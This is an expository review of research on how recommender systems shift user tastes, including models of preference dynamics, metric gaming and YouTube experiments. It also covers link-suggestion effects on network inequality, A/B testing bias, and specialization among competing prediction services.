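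In a simulation with two-dimensional tastes and 1,000 items, this recommender moved users' tastes around faster than softmax did. Users rated the items highly because their tastes kept moving towards what they saw, and they consumed a wide variety because their tastes kept changing. When tastes were fixed, it did worse than softmax.

The researchers treat this as a warning about both metrics. A platform that tested the two systems would conclude that the persistent one was better, even though it is designed to get its results by changing people. They add that a real algorithm with the same effect would probably be harder to spot, because nobody would have explicitly programmed it to do this.

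The counterexample works even though nobody has tested the mere-exposure equation on a platform, because it only has to show that engagement and entropy can both improve for a bad reason. Whether the reason is bad is a separate question, and the researchers say only that changing tastes in this way is "arguably" undesirable. Some people might enjoy being led from action to romance to documentaries, and neither metric can distinguish them from people who would resent it.

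### How the earlier models fare

Curmei and colleagues use their method to criticize earlier work. A 2019 model by Ray Jiang and others resembles mere exposure but lets interest in a topic grow without limit, which no real person's interest does. In the 2022 equations, tastes stay bounded because each step moves them only part of the way towards an item, its opposite or a baseline. Dimitris Kalimeris and others (2021) also predicted ever more extreme tastes, but in their model the system's estimate of a user directly changes the user. Curmei and colleagues object that this may get the causation wrong. A platform's estimate can presumably affect people only through what the platform shows them.

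They also criticize a 2021 paper by Micah Carroll, their own co-author Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and others. Its simulated users choose new preferences they expect to bring them more enjoyment. The idea comes from an economic theory of chosen preferences, but Carroll's group didn't discuss whether it applies to people using recommenders.

These are fair complaints, though the one about unlimited growth is less serious than it seems, because an equation can fail in the long run and still describe the first few months well. Curmei and colleagues also say a model is unlikely to match reality if its users end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. Users in their own mere-exposure model do this when the system always shows the top-scoring item.

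They make a stronger case for checking predictions, citing audits that found real platforms don't produce the strong polarization that theoretical models predict. At least some of those models are therefore probably wrong.

### What if people reject what they dislike?

In the mere-exposure equation, tastes move towards an item even if the user hates it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied a different rule, called biased assimilation, which comes from research on how opinions polarize. People move towards content they like and away from content they dislike:

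p⁺ ∝ p + η(p · v)v.

Here η is a step size. Item vectors have length 1, and the model rescales the taste vector to length 1 after each step.

The two rules can predict opposite effects from a single recommendation. Suppose a user with tastes of (1, 0) sees an item at (−0.6, 0.8), which they rate −0.6. With γ and η both at 0.1, mere exposure raises their rating to −0.44, while biased assimilation lowers it to −0.64. An experimenter could tell the rules apart by repeatedly showing people things they mildly dislike.

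If the system keeps showing one item under biased assimilation, the user's tastes quickly converge on that item if they liked it even slightly at first, and on its opposite if they disliked it. With η at 0.1, a rating of 0.1 rises to about 0.74 after 25 showings and above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, after 50. To get high ratings, the system therefore only has to find something the user slightly likes and keep showing it.

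Dean and Morgenstern therefore asked whether a system could leave users' tastes roughly unchanged. They showed that it can, if the catalogue is varied enough, by mixing items whose effects on those tastes cancel out. For instance, a user with tastes of (1, 0) could get a balanced mix of items at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The user likes both, but one pulls the second coordinate of their tastes up and the other pulls it down by the same amount. Dean and Morgenstern also gave conditions under which a system can infer a user's initial tastes from their reactions, even though each recommendation changes the user's tastes.

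Keeping tastes fixed is the opposite of what the persistent recommender does, but it isn't obviously right either. It would badly serve an action fan who wants to get into costume dramas.

Later work has studied both the mathematics and the question of which changes are acceptable. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) cites the 2022 paper as an example of psychological modelling. The 2025 paper analyses a system that treats tastes as fixed even though its recommendations change them. Under some conditions, the system still learns what people like. But systems that mostly show their current best guess and rarely try alternatives can polarize tastes, similar to what happened to Curmei's users under greedy selection.

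Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cover AI systems in general, including chatbots that people use as therapists or romantic partners. They want designers to govern how such systems change people's preferences, and one of their tests is whether people would endorse the change on reflection. They also divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants to long-term values. Curmei's models represent a person's tastes as a single vector, which can't separate these layers, so the models can't represent someone who enjoys a stream of videos but wishes they didn't.

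In *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, Haupt (2025) proposes asking people whether they regret what they have already consumed, and presents a tool for doing so. Their answers could help separate users who like being steered by recommendations from those who don't, which engagement data can't do.

### Experiments on YouTube

Testing these models requires following real people for longer than most laboratory studies do. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes an experiment that academics can run without YouTube's cooperation. Participants install a browser extension, which randomly assigns them to two groups. The control group sees YouTube's usual recommendations. For the treatment group, the extension replaces some of these with the generic ones a logged-out user would get. The plan was for 500 people in the United States to use the extension for three months.

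According to MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment*, the website for participants, the extension records which videos people click, where those videos were in the list and when people clicked them. It also keeps both the personalized and the generic recommendations for each interaction, so the researchers can measure how much they changed what each person saw. The researchers wanted to know whether personalization increases engagement, whether it reduces the diversity of what people watch, and whether generic recommendations favour popular videos.

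Curmei probably worked on the experiment, given her browser extensions and her projects with Haupt, who was at MIT. No results appear to have been published, and the summary of Haupt's dissertation doesn't mention any.

Even with results, it would be hard to tell whether tastes had changed. People in the treatment group would watch generic videos more often simply because they saw more of them. A cleaner test would give both groups the same recommendations at the end and compare what they chose. Personalization also biases a standard experiment's estimate of how much users have changed, because the system changes what it shows them as they change. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro et al., 2023) proposes new experimental designs to solve this problem.

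The best experimental evidence so far concerns political attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos. In four experiments on two political issues, just under 9,000 people chose what to watch from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted. They watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect.

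This counts against the idea that a short run of partisan videos radicalizes large numbers of people. It also suggests that political attitudes don't change as fast as tastes do in Curmei and colleagues' simulations. At the simulations' rate of 0.1, three videos would close 27% of the gap between a viewer's position and the videos', which an experiment of this size would probably have detected. But they chose that rate for illustration, and their models describe how much people like content. Someone could come to enjoy partisan videos without changing their mind about policy.

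Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. The first gap matters because effects on real platforms can take months to appear. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of lessons from industry, describes a YouTube experiment that made home-page recommendations more diverse for over four months. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew with time. When the music service Pandora changed how many adverts it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Neither effect would have shown up in a 23-minute experiment, though neither shows that anyone's tastes changed, since people may just have formed or dropped a habit.

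## What happens when many users and several services adapt to one another?

Curmei's models of changing tastes follow one person at a time. On a social network, suggesting a link to one person also affects others, because each new link gives people new friends of friends. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), including Curmei, simulated how such suggestions affect a network that is also growing on its own. Most earlier simulations had added only the suggested links to a fixed network.

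### How the simulated network grows

The researchers extended a 2007 model by Matthew Jackson and Brian Rogers, which reproduces some features of real networks. Each simulated person belongs to a group and has a vector of traits. At every step five people join, and the network changes in three phases:

- **Meeting strangers.** Each newcomer comes across 100 members at random. The chance of linking with any one of them rises with the inner product of their vectors.
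- **Meeting friends.** The newcomer then considers 100 friends of friends and links with each 5% of the time, which adds about five links.
- **Meeting recommendations.** While suggestions are switched on, every member, old or new, gets a suggested link and accepts it half the time.

The third phase and the trait vectors are new. The network started with 100 people in two equal groups, who linked within their own group slightly more often than by chance. One recommender suggested a random friend of a friend. Another suggested people with similar traits, using softmax selection with beta at 10, which picked the closest match about 80% of the time. The researchers switched the suggestions on for periods of different lengths, ran each setting five times, and compared the results with the same network growing without suggestions.

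### Why inequality falls and then rises

They measured inequality in the number of links with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and rises as a few people hold a larger share. Similarity-based suggestions increased inequality from the start. Friend-of-friend suggestions reduced it while they were running, because they favoured popular members less. After these suggestions stopped, inequality climbed well above what it would have been without them.

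This happens because people who joined before the suggestions stopped have many links, while those who join later have few. Suppose 100 members have 30 links each when the suggestions stop, and 100 newcomers then join with 10 links each. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.25, even if the older members gain no more links.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which people drop a random old link whenever they accept a suggested one. The later rise in inequality shrank, which supports this explanation but also means that the result depends on suggestions adding to people's links rather than replacing them. The model also never lets two existing members link without a suggestion. Later joiners on a real network could catch up this way, so the model may exaggerate the lasting gap.

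The suggestions also had indirect effects. Suppose Ana accepts a suggestion to link with Ben. Femi then joins, meets Ben by chance, and gets to know Ana through him. The algorithm didn't suggest the link between Femi and Ana, but it wouldn't exist without the earlier suggestion. After the suggestions stopped, such links kept forming at a constant rate as a share of all links to friends of friends.

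To measure the effect of these indirect links, the researchers reran the simulation but stopped newcomers from reaching anyone through a suggested link. Similarity-based suggestions had raised the tendency to link within one's own group, and friend-of-friend suggestions had lowered it. In both cases, the tendency returned to its natural level after the suggestions stopped, and it did so faster without the indirect links.

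### Why an ordinary A/B test misses this

Platforms usually test a feature by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing them with the other half. This works badly for link suggestions because each new link counts for both people it connects. Suppose 50 of 100 users get suggestions, and each of the 50 accepts one link to a random person. They gain 1.5 links each on average, 1 that they accepted and 0.5 from other treated users linking to them, while the untreated users gain 0.5. The test shows an effect of 1 link per person, but if all 100 users got suggestions, the average gain would be 2.

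Curmei reports in her dissertation that uncorrected A/B tests in the simulations often got even the direction of an effect wrong. Corrections, such as ignoring suggested links when measuring inequality in the untreated group, helped in some cases, but the tests still underestimated inequality among treated users. In most settings the errors grew with time. A test that ends while the suggestions are still running would show friend-of-friend suggestions reducing inequality and miss the later rise.

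Comparing a network before and after a change can also mislead. Clustering, which is high when a person's friends know each other, fell in the simulation even without suggestions, so a before-and-after comparison made friend-of-friend suggestions look about twice as harmful to clustering as they were. It also made similarity-based suggestions appear to reduce clustering when they had raised it.

The paper presents most of its effects as curves from invented networks, so their directions are more informative than their sizes. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter's most popular users gained the most links after the site introduced "Who To Follow" in 2010. That study compared the network before and after, so it could be affected by the bias Zhang and colleagues describe. Another study they cite, of Flickr and Tumblr, found that suggested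 links favoured popular users less than naturally formed links did.

### When users can change services

Users also choose between services, and each service learns mostly from the people who choose it. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues including Lillian Ratliff, Jamie Morgenstern and Maryam Fazel (2022) study where this process leads.

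Their model divides users into groups that can spread their time over several services. A group's risk is its average loss, meaning how badly a service's predictions fit it. The dynamics are risk-reducing if no update raises the average loss of whoever makes it, assuming the other side stays as it is. Groups might move gradually towards services that predict them better, for instance by the rule

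new share ∝ old share × exp(−γ × loss),

where a larger γ means faster switching. Services might retrain fully on their current users or adjust their models a little at a time.

Now suppose that 80% of users want a service at position 0 and 20% want one at 1, and that a user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. A single service minimizes

0.8θ² + 0.2(θ − 1)²,

which puts it at θ = 0.2. The majority's loss is 0.04 and the minority's is 0.64, for an average of 0.16. If there are two services, one can settle at 0 and the other at 1, and nobody loses anything.

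Two services could also both be at 0.2, each with half of each group. Neither group would then have a reason to move, so this is an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Suppose a tenth of the minority users at service A drift to service B. After retraining, A moves to about 0.18 and B to about 0.22. The majority now does slightly better at A and the minority at B. If everyone switches to the better service, the next retraining puts A at 0 and B at 1. If they switch gradually, the difference between the services still grows, but more slowly.

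### Why segmentation is stable

The general proof uses the total loss across all groups and services,

Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ αᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ),

where βᵢ is the size of group i, αᵢⱼ is the share of its time spent at service j, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) is its loss there. When users move to better services, this total can't rise. The same is true when services retrain. One group's loss can go up along the way, but the total never does.

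Suppose every service chooses the best model for its own users, however the users are divided. The total loss is then a concave function of the shares αᵢⱼ, which means its graph curves like an upside-down bowl. Its low points are therefore at the corners of the allowed region, where each group gives all its time to one service. In the example, the drift of a few minority users has already lowered the total loss from 0.16 to about 0.1597.

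A group of users can stay divided between services if the services are equally good for it and none could be better, though an arbitrarily small change in what people want can end the division. Curmei leaves out this exception when she calls segmentation "the only stable outcome" in her dissertation's abstract.

Dean and colleagues also used California census data to simulate three services predicting commute times for six racial groups, which ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population. The groups started out spread almost evenly across the services, and each group ended up with just one. Real markets show some segmentation too. Most people who stream music in China use Tencent, while Anghami leads in the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers don't claim that their mechanism is the main cause, and language and licensing are obvious alternatives.

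### Does competition help under-represented groups?

With only one service, poor predictions can lead a minority to use it less, which makes the predictions even worse for them. In the 80/20 example, if the minority halves its use, the service moves from 0.2 to 0.11 and the minority's loss rises from 0.64 to 0.79. A competitor that specializes in the minority would solve this, and Curmei argues that specialization "alleviates typical concerns of representation disparity". That claim is too general, because whether specialization helps depends on how many services there are, whether users can move, and where the services start.

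Adding services can lower the total loss but still hurt some users. Suppose 40% of users want 0, 20% want 1 and 40% want 2. A single service settles at 1, which is perfect for the middle group. If a second service enters, one can serve the users at 0 while the other settles at about 1.67 and serves everyone else. The average loss falls from 0.8 to 0.13, but the middle group's loss rises from 0 to 0.44. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues repeatedly split a service into two identical ones and let the market settle, until there were as many services as groups. The total loss fell there too, but some groups did worse after a new service arrived.

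Users also have to be able to leave. If a quarter of the minority in the 80/20 example can't leave the majority's service, that service settles at about 0.06. Those users' loss is then about 0.89, worse than the 0.64 they had with only one service. The segmentation theorem rules this out by assuming that groups keep moving until they can't do any better. A group that always spends 20% of its time at one service out of habit doesn't meet this condition.

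In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) assume that users go to a favourite platform out of habit with probability τ, however good it is, and otherwise to whichever predicts them best. They show that when τ is at least one half, one service can become arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even when a single model could serve everyone well. The service gets no data from the users it predicts badly, so it can't improve its predictions enough to attract them. They call this the overspecialization trap.

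This is consistent with the earlier result because the 2022 paper measures the loss people experience at the services they use, while the 2026 paper measures how well each service would do if everyone used it. In the 80/20 example, the specialized services at 0 and 1 would have average losses of 0.2 and 0.8 across the whole population, both worse than the single service's 0.16. These higher losses don't affect users who stay with their usual service, but they matter to anyone whose service closes or raises its prices.

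Narang and colleagues propose that a service should also learn from its rivals' predictions. It samples people from the whole population, queries other services for predictions about them, and trains on those predictions alongside its own users' data. It can do this even when every rival is overspecialized, provided it knows which platform each person prefers and queries that one.

They tested this on employment data for 38,221 people in Alabama, with five services and τ at 0.7. One service's accuracy across the population rose from about 60% to 78%, roughly a percentage point below a model trained on everyone's data. In a separate test, about 50 queries were enough to get most of the benefit. On MovieLens, the squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. But the vectors describing the MovieLens users came from their ratings, and a real service wouldn't have ratings from people who had never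 used it. The method therefore looks more practical for language models, where anyone can write a prompt and send it to a rival.

### Where the services start

Even if everyone moves freely, a market can settle on a bad division of users between services. Suppose 45% of users want 0, 45% want 1 and 10% want 5. The best arrangement for two services is one at 0.5, serving the two large groups, and the other at 5, for an average loss of 0.225. But if the services start at 0 and 1, the small group joins the one at 1 and pulls it to about 1.73. No group would then do better by switching, so the market stays there with an average loss of 1.31 and a loss of about 10.7 for the small group. Dean and colleagues give a similar example whose printed numbers don't add up, but they are right that the gap between the settled loss and the best possible one can be arbitrarily large.

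In *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users*, Bose, Curmei and colleagues (2023), a group that includes all five authors of the 2022 paper, look for better starting points. The difficulty is that a provider has no data on what users want until it offers them something. Their algorithm, AcQUIre, therefore builds the services one at a time:

1. Pick a user at random, learn what they want, and build the first service for them.
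2. Let everyone use the best service available and measure their losses.
3. Pick another user, with probability proportional to their loss, and build a service for them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k services.

In the example with users at 0, 1 and 5, this gives one of the two services to the small group about 83% of the time, and the market then settles on the best division. Picking two users purely at random would include someone from the small group 19% of the time.

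The algorithm generalizes k-means++, a standard way to choose starting points for clustering. Bose and colleagues prove that, on average over its random choices,

total loss ≤ K(2 + log k) × the lowest possible total loss,

where K depends on how similar the users within each ideal cluster are. If the loss is an ordinary distance, K is 4. The bound is then about 17 times the best possible loss with 10 services and 26 times with 100. So the guarantee weakens slowly as services are added, but it is loose to begin with, and the experiments are better evidence that the method is useful.

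Those experiments used commute times in 7,025 zip-code areas and MovieLens ratings from 1,000 groups of viewers, with 500 runs of each method. AcQUIre did best overall. Always building the next service for the worst-served group worked well for the first few services, but on the commuting data it did worse than random choice as the number of services grew, probably because it keeps targeting outliers. When the researchers let users and services keep adapting, the markets that started with AcQUIre settled faster and at a lower total loss.

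A minority can be badly served even when the total loss is low, so Bose and colleagues also designed a version that aims to reduce the average loss of the worst-off demographic group. It gives people from smaller groups a higher chance of being picked. Its guarantee is weaker by a factor equal to the number of groups, and the constant K also changes.

Both versions assume that one provider builds all the services and can measure every user's loss. A streaming company could use either version to design several recommendation models for its own customers. Rival companies would have to coordinate their starting points, and a company that expected to get the large groups of users would have little reason to agree.
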